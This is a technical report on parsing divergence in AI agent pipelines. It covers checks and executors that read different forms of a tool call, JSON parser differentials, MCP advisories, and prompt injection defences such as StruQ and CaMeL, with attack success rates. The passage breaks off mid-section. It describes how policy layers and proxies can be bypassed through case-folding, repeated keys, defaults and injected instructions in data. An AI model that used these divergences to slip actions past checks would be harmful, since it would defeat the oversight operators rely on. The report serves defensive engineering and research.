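# Parsing divergence between validation and execution in AI agent pipelines

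## Checking one form of an input and acting on another

An AI agent is a language model connected to programs that can act, for example by searching a database, editing a file or sending money. Most builders put a check between the model and the action, such as a filter that scans text, a rule that compares an argument with a limit, a second model that judges the step, or a person who clicks "approve". Parsing divergence is the fault that arises when the check reads one form of the content and the action follows from another. The check's verdict can then be correct for the form it read but not apply to the action.

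In this report, a *representation* is the form content takes at a given point in the pipeline, such as raw bytes, decoded text, a parsed object, a rendered page, tokens or a summary. The *check* is whichever component or person decides whether content or an action may proceed. The *executor* is the component that carries out the action, such as a tool server, a shell or a file system. *Divergence* means that the check and either the executor or the model derive different content from nominally the same input.

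### The path of a request

A customer asks an online shop's AI support agent for a refund. The model writes tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and produce text. The provider's interface, the web service through which a company offers its model, turns those tokens into a *tool call*, which consists of a tool's name and a JSON object of arguments (JSON is a common text format for structured data). Here the name might be `refund` and the object `{"amount": 9000}`. The *harness*, the program that passes the model's tool calls to tools and returns the results, receives the call. The model has no direct connection to the payment system, so its calls must pass through the harness, where the builder can check them.

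Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard with three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that contains the model. It enforces security policy, collects the user's consent and creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The server offers the tools. Conversation history stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it prevents a refund server from checking the history to find that the customer and agent had been talking about yen.

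Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, describes how a client requests a list of tools and then calls one. Each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments it expects. Servers must validate all tool inputs. Clients should show the inputs to the user before calling the server, and should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Companies can also add a gateway between client and server. In a worked example from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, every call goes through a gateway, and a server framework then validates the arguments against the schema before the ledger runs.

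Before any money moves, the refund is represented in turn as tokens, JSON text, an object in the harness, perhaps a sentence in a confirmation window, JSON text again on the network, an object in the server, and a request to a bank. A *hop* is a point where one component passes content to the next, and the content's encoding may change at any hop. A check at one hop reads the representation that exists there.

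### When a check is sound

Let x be the input and P the policy, a rule that allows or denies actions. The check derives its own reading of the input, f(x), and applies P to that. The executor derives g(x) and acts on it. The check is *sound* if the following holds for every x:

> if P allows f(x), then P would allow g(x).

The condition restricts only which calls a check may allow. Blocking a call that P would have allowed is a nuisance but doesn't violate the condition. Even a check that blocks every call is sound, though useless, so a builder has to count wrongly refused calls separately.

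The condition also allows f(x) and g(x) to differ, as long as the difference cannot change the verdict. For example, the check and the executor can list the arguments in different orders without affecting whether a refund is within the limit. But whether a difference is harmless depends on the policy, which can change. If a shop's policy looks only at amounts, it doesn't matter if the two components treat accented letters in a customer's name differently. Once the shop adds a list of blocked customers, that difference can change the verdict, even though neither parser has changed.

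A sound check can also enforce the wrong limit, if P itself is wrong. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers on what happens once an agent's decisions reach the operating system, and found that every enforcement mechanism among them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy itself.

In the refund example, the shop's policy allows refunds up to 10,000 yen. The model sends a call with the amount 9000 and no currency, because the schema makes currency optional. The check treats the amount as yen, so f(x) is "refund 9,000 yen", which is under the limit and is allowed. The server fills in its default currency, US dollars, so g(x) is "refund 9,000 dollars". At an illustrative rate of 150 yen to the dollar, the customer receives 1.35 million yen, 135 times the limit. P allows f(x) but would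 have denied g(x), and one such x is enough to make the check unsound.

This example involves no attacker. The model left out an optional field, and the two programs each followed a defensible convention. Schema validation would have passed the call, since the amount is a number and no required field is missing. Unit tests of the check and of the server would also pass. Even the logs might match, with "9000, allowed" from the check and "9000, paid" from the server. Real programs also differ over default values, and "Parsing structured tool calls once" gives the measurements.

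### Four sources of divergence

**Different parsing.** The refund belongs here if parsing includes filling in an object's default values. The narrower and better-known case is the *parser differential*, in which two parsers read the same bytes differently. A full stop inside a number is a decimal point in some countries and a thousands separator in others, so two libraries with different regional settings can disagree by a factor of a thousand. Ali and Smith write in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that such differences are hard to detect because it is difficult to separate a parser from the code around it and to prove two parsers equivalent. They add that the components involved may each appear free of bugs.

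Sometimes the check receives only a rendering or summary of the input. For example, a confirmation window that reads "Refund 9,000 to this customer?" omits the currency. Suppose the policy allows a refund of 9,000 yen but denies one of 9,000 dollars. Both calls produce the same window, so a reviewer who sees only the window cannot tell them apart, however careful they are. The reviewer can allow both, which is unsound, or refuse both, which blocks a legitimate refund. A summary can support a sound and useful check only if it preserves every distinction the policy depends on.

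**Names that resolve differently.** The check and the executor may use the same string but look it up in different places. "Customer 4417" can be one person in the test database and another in the live one. Tool names can also be ambiguous. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's name need only be unique within its own server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A client that combines them should distinguish the tools, for example by adding a prefix. The name a server gives itself is not enough to distinguish them, because it isn't guaranteed to be unique either.

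**State that changes later.** The two readings agree at the time of the check but differ by the time of execution, for example because an administrator switched the server's default currency from yen to dollars while an approval waited in a queue. The interval between check and action is usually called *time of check to time of use*. In the notation above, both readings depend on the state of the world as well as on x, and the check used an earlier state than the executor did. In MCP, a server's list of tools may change, while clients may keep a copy for as long as the server permits (five minutes in the specification's sample response), so a client can check a call against a tool definition that the server has already replaced. Rashidi found that researchers treat time-of-check races and threats to MCP as separate literatures, although both concern a check on state that may no longer hold.

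A single call can have more than one of these problems, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others, so it helps to identify which ones are present.

### Three remedies

The most direct repair is to give the check and the executor the same object. One component parses the call once, fills in every default and passes the result to both, so f(x) and g(x) are equal by construction. In the shop, that component would produce "9,000 US dollars", the check would deny it, and the server would have no default left to apply. The main difficulty is that the refund server may belong to another company, with its own parser and conventions, and every hop that turns the object back into text allows the two sides to interpret it differently again. If the object contains only a name, what the name refers to can also change after the check, so the object has to contain or uniquely identify what the name referred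 to when the check ran.

A builder who cannot share the object can reject ambiguous input, which shrinks the set of x for which the condition has to hold. The shop would make currency a required field and reject any call without one. MCP adopted this remedy in its July 2026 revision. The tool name and method now appear in a web request's headers as well as its body, so that gateways can route calls without opening the body. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, servers reject requests in which the headers and body disagree. Without that rule, a gateway could approve the tool named in the header while the server ran a different tool named in the body.

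The specification also restricts arguments that a tool's author copies into headers. They cannot use JSON's general `number` type, and integers must stay within the range where ordinary floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number exactly.

Refusing an input causes less trouble for an agent than for a person filling in a form. Model Context Protocol has clients pass errors about invalid arguments back to the model, which can then correct the call and try again. The Agentic AI Foundation example includes the same kind of repair step. A repair should usually take one extra round trip. But refusal depends on somebody knowing which inputs are ambiguous. Neither programmer in the refund example would have called a missing currency ambiguous, since each had a clear idea of what it meant.

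The remaining remedy is to limit what the executor can do, which restricts the range of g. If the refund server's account can pay only in yen, and the bank refuses any single payment above 10,000 yen, then no misreading upstream can produce a 9,000-dollar refund. The limit is itself a check, but the bank applies it to the same payment it is about to make, so what is checked is also what is acted on. The limit also holds against divergences that nobody has discovered yet, so it belongs in a pipeline even when the other two remedies are in place. But it is a blunt control, because the bank can cap the amount of a refund but cannot check whether the customer was owed one.

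### Older work on the same problem

Security researchers encountered this problem long before there were agents. *Language-theoretic security* treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and the code that reads them as a recogniser for that language. The field's central article, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2013), attributes a large share of modern insecurity to the design of protocols and to the messages that components exchange. A technical report with the same title (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) gives the argument at greater length. A sender encodes a message M with a function E, and a receiver decodes it with a function D. If D(E(M)) differs from M, the receiver may take an action that the sender did not anticipate.

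In one case involving web certificates, which confirm a site's identity, the certificate authority read the site's name as a string with a stated length, while some browsers read it only up to the first null character. The authority therefore signed for one name, and those browsers accepted the certificate for another. The difference disappears if both read the name by its stated length.

The report concludes from cases like this that when components exchange streams of bytes, security depends on their performing equivalent computations on those bytes. It adds that for nondeterministic context-free languages and more complex ones, no algorithm can decide in general whether two grammars describe the same language. Developers therefore can't count on proving two independent parsers equivalent, which favours simple input formats and a single parser.

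Soundness, as used here, is weaker than equivalence because it allows any difference that the policy ignores. Equivalence, where a builder can achieve it, has the advantage of holding for every policy, including those not yet written.

Sassaman and colleagues describe a forerunner of each of the three remedies. Dejector, a 2005 tool that screened database queries, reused PostgreSQL's own grammar, while several rival tools used another grammar without proving that the two matched. As a result, Dejector worked only with one revision of the PostgreSQL parser. Sassaman and colleagues also object that the old internet maxim that programs should be liberal in what they accept improves interoperability but makes parsing less consistent. Finally, they extend the principle of least privilege, under which a component gets only the powers it needs, to the computing power that an input can use.

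The report does not consider it a viable solution to guard a vulnerable program with a monitor that duplicates the program's parsing of the input. This criticism applies only partly to agents. A refund limit enforces a business rule that the server may not have, so removing the check would not be an improvement. The warning against checks that separately reconstruct what the executor will do still applies.

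Practitioners are more likely to meet this problem in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring flaws run by the American non-profit MITRE. *CWE-436*, "Interpretation Conflict", covers a product that handles inputs or steps differently from another product and acts wrongly because it misjudges the other's state. MITRE finds the flaw mostly in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus software and other intermediaries that allow or deny traffic based on how they expect the endpoints to behave. A check in an agent pipeline fits that description well. The parent entry, "Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities", also describes the refund example. A narrower entry beneath CWE-436 now covers parser differentials specifically.

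MITRE's *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize", describes the error of checking an input before normalising it. The *canonical form* of a value is the one agreed way to write it, so that equal meanings have equal bytes, and *normalisation* rewrites an input into that form. In MITRE's example, a program tests whether a file path begins with a permitted directory and only then resolves the path, which may lead outside that directory. The program should instead resolve the path first and test the result. MITRE adds that a program should not decode the same input twice, because if the check reads the text after one round of decoding and the executor applies a second, f and g differ again. This advice applies only to inputs that have a canonical form. A file path can have one, but a paragraph of English can have several readings with no rule for choosing between them. "Separating what can be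 parsed exactly from what can only be interpreted" discusses this problem.

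## Separating what can be parsed exactly from what can only be interpreted

A builder can share one parse between the check and the executor, or refuse ambiguous input, only for kinds of input that can be parsed exactly. So the first design decision is which inputs to parse exactly. In a refund request, the order number can be parsed this way, but the customer's account of how the teapot cracked has to be interpreted.

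### What a grammar settles

A *grammar* is a set of rules that determines which strings belong to a language and how each one breaks into parts. A parser applies the rules and produces a *parse tree*, which records the parts and how they nest. Some grammars are ambiguous, so certain strings have more than one tree. Without a rule about which operation comes first, 2 + 3 × 4 has one tree that gives 14 and another that gives 20. Language designers add a precedence rule to leave only one. Many computer languages are deterministic context-free languages. Every language in this class has an unambiguous grammar and can be parsed in time proportional to the input's length.

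Once each input has only one parse tree, a builder can define a canonical form and test mechanically whether two readings are equal. For a refund call, a program could sort the argument names, write each number in one agreed way and drop optional spaces. The check and the server would each do this to what they parsed. If the resulting bytes differ, the pipeline can stop before any money moves, without anyone having to judge whether the difference is important. The test covers only structure, so it would miss the earlier mix-up of yen and dollars, in which both programs parsed the same number.

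English has no grammar that binds speaker and listener to one reading of a sentence. Linguists write grammars that describe how people speak, but what a sentence means depends on who said it, when and about what. Comparing two sentences byte by byte shows only whether the wording is the same.

### One sentence, two refunds

Suppose a customer ordered four mugs at 2,000 yen each and four plates at 1,500 yen each. One mug and two plates arrived broken, and an employee tells the shop's agent, "Refund the mugs and the plates that arrived broken."

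If "that arrived broken" applies to both nouns, the right call is `{"mugs": 1, "plates": 2}`, which comes to 5,000 yen. If it applies only to the plates, the right call is `{"mugs": 4, "plates": 2}`, which comes to 11,000 yen. Most people would pick the first because they know how shops work. The sentence "bring the baby and the toys that are on the floor" has the same structure, but most people would attach the clause to the toys alone.

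Suppose a second model checks the employee's sentence against the shop's limit of 10,000 yen. It takes the first reading and allows 5,000 yen, while the agent takes the second and pays 11,000. Checking the tool call instead of the sentence would prevent this, because a program can add up the amounts in the call and deny it. But if the customer had ordered three mugs, the second reading would cost 9,000 yen. The check would allow that payment because it is under the limit, and the shop would overpay by 4,000 yen, since even an exact parse of the call shows only what the agent is about to do, not what the employee meant.

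SQL, the language most databases use for queries, has the same problem but resolves it with a rule. It groups AND before OR, so a search for "mug OR plate AND broken" returns every mug but only the broken plates. A programmer who wanted something else can look up the rule and add brackets.

A builder also can't count on one model to read a sentence the same way each time. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that repeated runs of one test can produce different tool calls. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that even greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, can vary with how the provider's server groups requests into batches. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which question-answering agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct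 sequences of actions per ten runs. Some of those sequences may have been different ways to reach the same answer, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agents misread something, although inconsistency did predict failure.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) introduces *UnderSpecBench*, a benchmark that is closer to the refund case. Each of its 69 families of infrastructure tasks keeps the environment and the safe action fixed and varies how clearly the instruction states the intent, the target and how far the damage could spread. Across five agent configurations, ambiguity about the target was the main source of actions on the wrong target. Cues about the extent of the damage had only a weak effect, so it is unwise to assume that an agent will be careful when a mistake could do widespread damage.

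A malformed tool call causes an error that the model can correct, but an ambiguous sentence causes no error, so the ambiguity comes to light only if the model asks about it. Search agents rarely ask when given ambiguous queries, according to work cited in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026). It therefore makes sense to list every value the policy depends on (amount, currency, recipient, order number) and give each one a typed field. Text that no rule depends on can stay as prose.

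### Why escaping has no exact counterpart

Prose in a pipeline must also be interpreted to decide whether it is an instruction at all. Databases had this problem first. If a program pastes a customer's name into the text of an SQL query, punctuation in the name can end the string early, and the database will parse the rest as part of the query. Escaping marks that punctuation as literal, which works because SQL's grammar determines exactly where a string ends. Prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, are safer still because the program sends the query template and the name separately, so the name never becomes part of the query's syntax. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back to early payphones, which carried control signals over the same channel as the caller's voice until engineers separated the two.

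The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls into a single stream of tokens, and a language model computes the next token from all of it. Software can put reserved marker tokens between the parts and strip those markers from incoming data, so that an outsider can't forge a boundary. Escaping gives SQL the same protection against forged boundaries, but a database also won't execute the contents of a string, however they're worded. In a model, tokens from a retrieved email enter the same calculation as tokens from the developer. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email but can't guarantee that it won't. *Prompt injection* means placing text in content that a model will read so that the model follows it as an instruction.

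In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. He argues that a SQL engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in a query, and that parameterised queries enforce this distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, without distinguishing instructions from data. Detecting injections, marking data as data and training models to prioritise instructions all try to impose the distinction on a technology that doesn't make it. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

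David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can get it to use. He therefore advises putting deterministic safeguards around the model's actions and reducing its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable.

This argument is based on how current models work, not on measurements, and its conclusion is only likely. A future architecture might keep instructions and data apart. For now, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims a guarantee, since a single text that gets through would refute it. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a defence that catches 99% of attacks fails in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

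### StruQ: exact boundaries, learned obedience

Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about the comparison with SQL and try to build the missing part with their system, StruQ (USENIX Security Symposium, 2025). The developer passes the prompt and the outside data as two separate arguments, together called a *structured query*.

The front end, an ordinary program, deletes any text in the data that would turn into a reserved marker. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the pieces on either side into another. It then writes the prompt and the data into a fixed template, with markers in front of each. Up to this point the design is exact, and the filtered data cannot contain a marker.

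The model still has to be trained to follow the markers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on a standard set of instructions and answers. They left half the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example included data, they added a second instruction to that data, sometimes after a fake answer and imitation markers. The target output was always the answer to the original instruction, so the training rewarded ignoring any instruction that came after the data marker.

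Handwritten attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against undefended models and at most 2% of the time against StruQ. Automated attacks tailored to each prompt succeeded more often. One uses a second language model to write the injected text, and StruQ cut its success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral. The strongest attack, which needs access to the model's internals, still succeeded against StruQ 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

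StruQ had little effect on usefulness as measured by AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Llama's score went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. AlpacaEval scores text answers and doesn't involve tools, so these results are weak evidence about agents. Builders who use a model through a provider's API also usually can't retrain it this way themselves and have to rely on the provider to do it. OpenAI did deploy a related scheme, with more than two levels of authority, in GPT-4o mini.

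The filter works on every input, but the model only tends to follow the markers, and under the strongest attack it failed to do so more than half the time. Newer models may follow them much more reliably, but the filter would still guarantee only the boundary.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google and ETH Zurich, SaTML 2026) describes CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that doesn't rely on a model to ignore instructions in data. CaMeL builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In Willison's example, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

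1. The planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, parses the program and runs it. The plan is fixed before anything opens the email.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a declared type, here an email address. The value goes into a variable that the planning model never sees.
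4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. These tags are called *capabilities*. The address inherits the email's tag because it came from the email.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user.

The last two steps are there because a fixed plan can still receive a bad value. For example, a misleading email could supply the wrong address to an otherwise correct program. Willison credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this gap in the original pattern.

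Since the plan is a program, other software can examine it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates plans into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, which searches every path through those states, to test rules such as "isolating a computer from the network requires approval". If a path breaks a rule, no tool runs, and the planning model receives that path so it can repair the plan. The translation assumes a loop can run any number of times, which may block some safe plans but doesn't make the checker miss unsafe ones. A model checker can't search an English instruction this way because nobody can list all its possible readings.

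CaMeL reduces usefulness much more than StruQ does. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* on 112 multi-step professional tasks with several cooperating agents. Without any policies, it reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code to parse a tool's result before seeing one, so the team had to add a full description of every tool's output format.

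In a security test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for nearly all of the 12.9%. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without an added defence, but the researchers caution that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general immunity. The case for using CaMeL with the strongest models therefore depends more on its guarantee than on any measured drop in successful attacks.

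Enabling the policies lowers task completion further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports three runs of CaMeL on each of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of the tasks with policies off and 37.5% with policies on. The confidence intervals are wide because there are so few tasks, but *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) reports a similar fall in its own system, which also plans first. Enabling flow control cut that system's success rate on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans that passed a tool's output to a more sensitive action.

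Many ordinary requests, such as paying the amount on an invoice, require an agent to act on untrusted input. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends making it impossible for such input to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. Followed strictly, that principle rules out paying the invoice unless a person approves it. Willison worries that people who have to approve many actions start saying yes to everything. Somebody also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete.

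Much still depends on interpretation. Given the sentence about mugs and plates, the planning model would choose one reading and write a valid program for it. The declared type ensures that the quarantined model returns an email address, but not that the address is Bob's. Some requests also leave the choice of actions to natural-language text. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. In runs with policies off, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that did whatever the file said, which allowed an attack to succeed.

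The separation can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when one CaMeL agent writes a tool's output into an English message to another, the second agent's planning model treats the whole message as its user's request. They fixed this by sending the instruction and the data separately. No attack in their test succeeded afterwards, but task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

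### Formal syntaxes disagree too

Exact formats also diverge in practice. JSON leaves several choices open, as "Parsing structured tool calls once" explains, and CaMeL is another example. Garby and colleagues note that its flow rules are defined only by the Python code that implements them. When they studied that code, they found that inserting an untrusted value into a string removed the value's untrusted status. They say that such behaviour "could be regarded as bugs", and it's hard to make a stronger claim without a specification.

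A formal syntax doesn't guarantee that parsers will agree, but it does allow a fix that covers every input. Garby and colleagues wrote down the rules for their own interpreter and used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the interpreter follows them on every input. The MCP rule that a request's headers must match its body is similar, since it removes disagreement between the two for every server that follows the specification.

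A shop could try the same with English by decreeing that "that arrived broken" always applies to both nouns. But employees would forget the rule, the model would apply it unreliably, and an employee who wanted to refund all the mugs would get the wrong result. Making staff write strictly enough for the rule to work would amount to inventing a formal language, and a form with boxes for item and quantity would be easier to use. Where the text has to remain prose, the shop can make misreadings rarer by having the agent ask for clarification, or less harmful by capping the refund.

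The verified interpreter has the same limit. Attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task where the agent had to make a payment as a file instructed and the file contained a false payment request. The agent's plan had marked the file's contents as acceptable, which the rules permit. Without that marking, the attack fails, but the agent also can't complete the task when the payment request is genuine. A second model could judge whether the file looks suspicious, though its verdict may change with the wording ("Judging an action by a model or from a summary"). A bank could instead require the payee's account number to match one the customer has already registered, which a program can check exactly.

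## Parsing structured tool calls once

Two programs can parse the same valid JSON and get different tool calls. JSON's grammar is exact, but it leaves some decisions to whoever writes the parser, such as what to do when an object has two values for the same name.

A tool call passes through many parsers. The provider's interface often returns the arguments as a JSON document inside a string, which later components must parse again. A gateway may translate the call into another provider's format. The client's software development kit (SDK, a library for connecting to a service), the agent framework, the validator and the executor may then each use a different JSON library. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces this path and measures how often the components disagree.

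### Six steps from bytes to a call

Turning bytes into a call takes six steps, and each one leaves a choice open.

1. Find where the arguments end. Providers often stream them in pieces, and a stream can stop early. When the researchers cut one off in the middle of the number 12, a parser in LangChain, a popular agent framework, closed the object and returned 1. Another framework passed on the unfinished text, and strict parsers rejected it.
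2. Decode the characters. JSON lets a writer replace any character with an escape, a short code that begins with a backslash. All the parsers in the study decoded escapes alike, but a filter that searches the raw text sees the code instead of the letter.
3. Build the object. The parser has to decide which value counts if a name appears twice, and whether names that differ only in capital letters are the same name.
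4. Assign types. A 12 in quotation marks could be text or a number, and an integer may be too large for the parser's number type.
5. Validate the arguments against the tool's schema. Some components fill in default values or remove fields that the schema doesn't mention, and others leave the object as it is.
6. Match each result to its call. A response can contain several calls, each with an ID. If one component matches by position and another by ID, a verdict on one call can end up attached to a different one.

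Step 3 has the longest history. In *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, also known as RFC 8259, Bray (2017) writes that the names in an object "SHOULD be unique", which in internet standards is a recommendation that allows exceptions. He adds that software behaves unpredictably when names repeat. Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and some return every pair. In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013) wrote that ideally the word would be "must", but that it was too late to change it. He suggested a rule that parsers should reject repeated names or, failing that, must keep the last one, but RFC 8259 doesn't include it.

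A builder can still refuse repeated names. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel specification of the same format, allows a program to restrict which valid texts it will process. Bray requires a parser to accept every text that fits the grammar, but a harness can refuse the call afterwards if its parser reports the repetition. Many parsers silently discard the extra value, so this is worth testing first.

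Step 4 has a clearer boundary, at the 16-digit integer 2⁵³ − 1. Bray lets programs limit the range and precision of numbers, and notes that they will agree exactly on integers up to that size. A shop with 17-digit order numbers should therefore send them as strings.

### Defaults and undeclared fields

Developers describe a tool's arguments in JSON Schema, which lets them declare a default value for a field. Validation does not use this value to fill in a missing field, according to *Annotations* in the JSON Schema documentation. But *Modifying data during validation* describes an option in Ajv, a widely used validator, that does fill it in and changes the original data. One setting also treats nulls and empty strings as missing. Turning on this option can therefore change what the executor receives.

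As with the missing currency in the refund example, a default can decide whether a call breaks the policy. Suppose a file-sharing tool's optional `audience` field defaults to "everyone", and a call to share a confidential file omits it. A check that doesn't fill in defaults finds no prohibited audience, so the call passes and the executor shares the file with everyone.

Undeclared fields cause the opposite problem. They are in the call, but a check that looks only at declared fields misses them. A schema accepts fields it doesn't mention unless its author sets `additionalProperties` to false. Whether those fields reach the tool depends on the software between the check and the tool. The handlers in the official MCP SDKs drop them, but Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found from source code that some gateways forward every field when they translate a call.

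The check and the executor can also use different schemas for the same tool, for example when the server's owner adds a field after the operator has approved the old version. The model sees the new schema and fills in its fields. In one test with an added required field, models supplied a value in 24 of 25 trials even though no instruction mentioned the field. A check that still uses the old schema treats the new field as undeclared and, by default, allows it.

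### How often components disagree

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical bytes to twelve parsers and five schema validators. Eleven of the parsers ran as deployed, giving 55 pairs, and in 43 of them the two components read at least one test input differently. Those inputs were 22 small JSON documents written to contain a repeated name or a near-copy of one. Ordinary inputs produced no disagreement in any pair. The result therefore shows how many combinations of components can disagree, not how often everyday calls fail.

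Decoders disagree over names because they differ in which copy of a repeated name they keep and which names they treat as the same field. These design choices matter more than the programming language. Two decoders written in Go disagreed with each other, while two official MCP SDKs agreed on all 22 inputs.

Those two SDKs did differ over types. Of the 22 type inputs that at least one of them accepted, both accepted only one. The other 21 reflect only two differences in behaviour, since 20 involved very large integers and one involved a number in quotation marks. Both differences could still matter to a policy that limits a quantity, because the check might evaluate text where the executor receives a number.

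Disagreements also arose without an attacker. In November 2026, the researchers collected 1,120 sets of arguments from six commercial models, generally with 40 calls per model for each of four tools. One tool had an optional field with a default value. Five of the six models left that field out in all 40 calls, so a component that filled in defaults always ended up with a different call from one that didn't. GPT-5.4-mini left out a different optional field in 31 of 40 calls. These rates don't show how often models omit optional fields in general, because each set of 40 calls repeats one task with one tool. But leaving out an optional field is correct, so there is little reason to expect better models to remove this source of disagreement.

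OpenAI's strict mode, which forces a model's output to match the schema, always produced complete calls. It also rejected all 80 requests in which the schema used `oneOf`, a keyword for listing alternatives. Google's Gemini models also rejected their `oneOf` requests, while OpenAI's default mode accepted the same schema. A developer who switches providers may therefore have to rewrite the schema, which creates another opportunity for the validator and executor to use different versions.

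To find out how common these features are, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 public MCP servers: the 100 most-used servers in one registry and six official reference servers. Every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level. Almost none specified a JSON Schema version, so each component applies its own default version.

The collection contained 4,693 distinct schemas, and 558 of them (11.9%) led to different arguments or verdicts across components. For 17 schemas, the validators disagreed about whether the schema was valid. The other 541 gave the executor different arguments depending on whether a component filled in defaults. Many of these differences are probably harmless. A default page size for search results rarely affects a policy, but a default audience or currency can. The 558 schemas came from 64 of the 106 servers, so a builder who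 connects an agent to several popular servers will probably have at least one of them.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also turned some of these disagreements into working attacks, in which a check approved one call and the executor ran another.

### A repair that moved the disagreement

Released software has had the same fault. Until February 2026, the official MCP SDK for Go ignored letter case in field names, because Go's standard JSON decoder does. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling functions on another machine, and its names are case-sensitive. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), a policy layer that looked for exact names could miss a message that the SDK accepted. The TypeScript and Python SDKs would have rejected the same message. The maintainers fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-27896)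 in version 1.3.1 by switching to a case-sensitive decoder.

The new decoder also had a loose rule, which ignored a null character at the end of a name. If a message contained the same name with and without the null character, the decoder used the later value, so the SDK and the policy layer could again read different values. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026), catalogued as GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj, appeared three weeks after the first advisory and gives this flaw a higher severity score, 8.2 against 7.0. Version 1.4.1 of the SDK includes a fix from the decoder's maintainers.

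Each repair removed the difference it targeted. But as long as the check and the executor parse separately, the builder depends on someone finding and reporting the next difference. It is better for a decoder to reject ambiguous input than to pick one interpretation. By default, Go's newer decoder rejects repeated names and matches names exactly. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also set it to reject unknown fields, it rejected all 22 of their inputs with repeated or near-identical names.

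The third case involves Envoy AI Gateway, which routes MCP messages to servers. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026, GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg) describes a proxy that checked the tool name before the message reached the gateway. The gateway ignored letter case, so it could read a different tool name from the same message. It then wrote a new message with that name in the standard spelling and sent it to the server. The proxy logged "ALLOWED" for a harmless tool, but the server ran a tool that the proxy's policy prohibited.

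By that point the message was valid JSON, and nothing indicated a problem to the server. The gateway had rewritten the call after the check, the order CWE-180 warns against. The advisory recommends matching names exactly, rejecting unknown fields in the protocol's reserved parts of a message, and leaving messages unchanged unless there is a good reason to rewrite them. Version 0.6.0 of the gateway contains the fix.

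The proxy's log accurately recorded what the proxy had read, but someone investigating the incident would conclude from it that the prohibited tool had never run. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend logging what the executor receives beside what the check approved, so that a mismatch is visible. This helps only after the fact, but it is easy to add to a pipeline whose parsers nobody can change yet.

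### The shared parse

A *shared parse* gives the check and the executor the same object. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend roughly this procedure:

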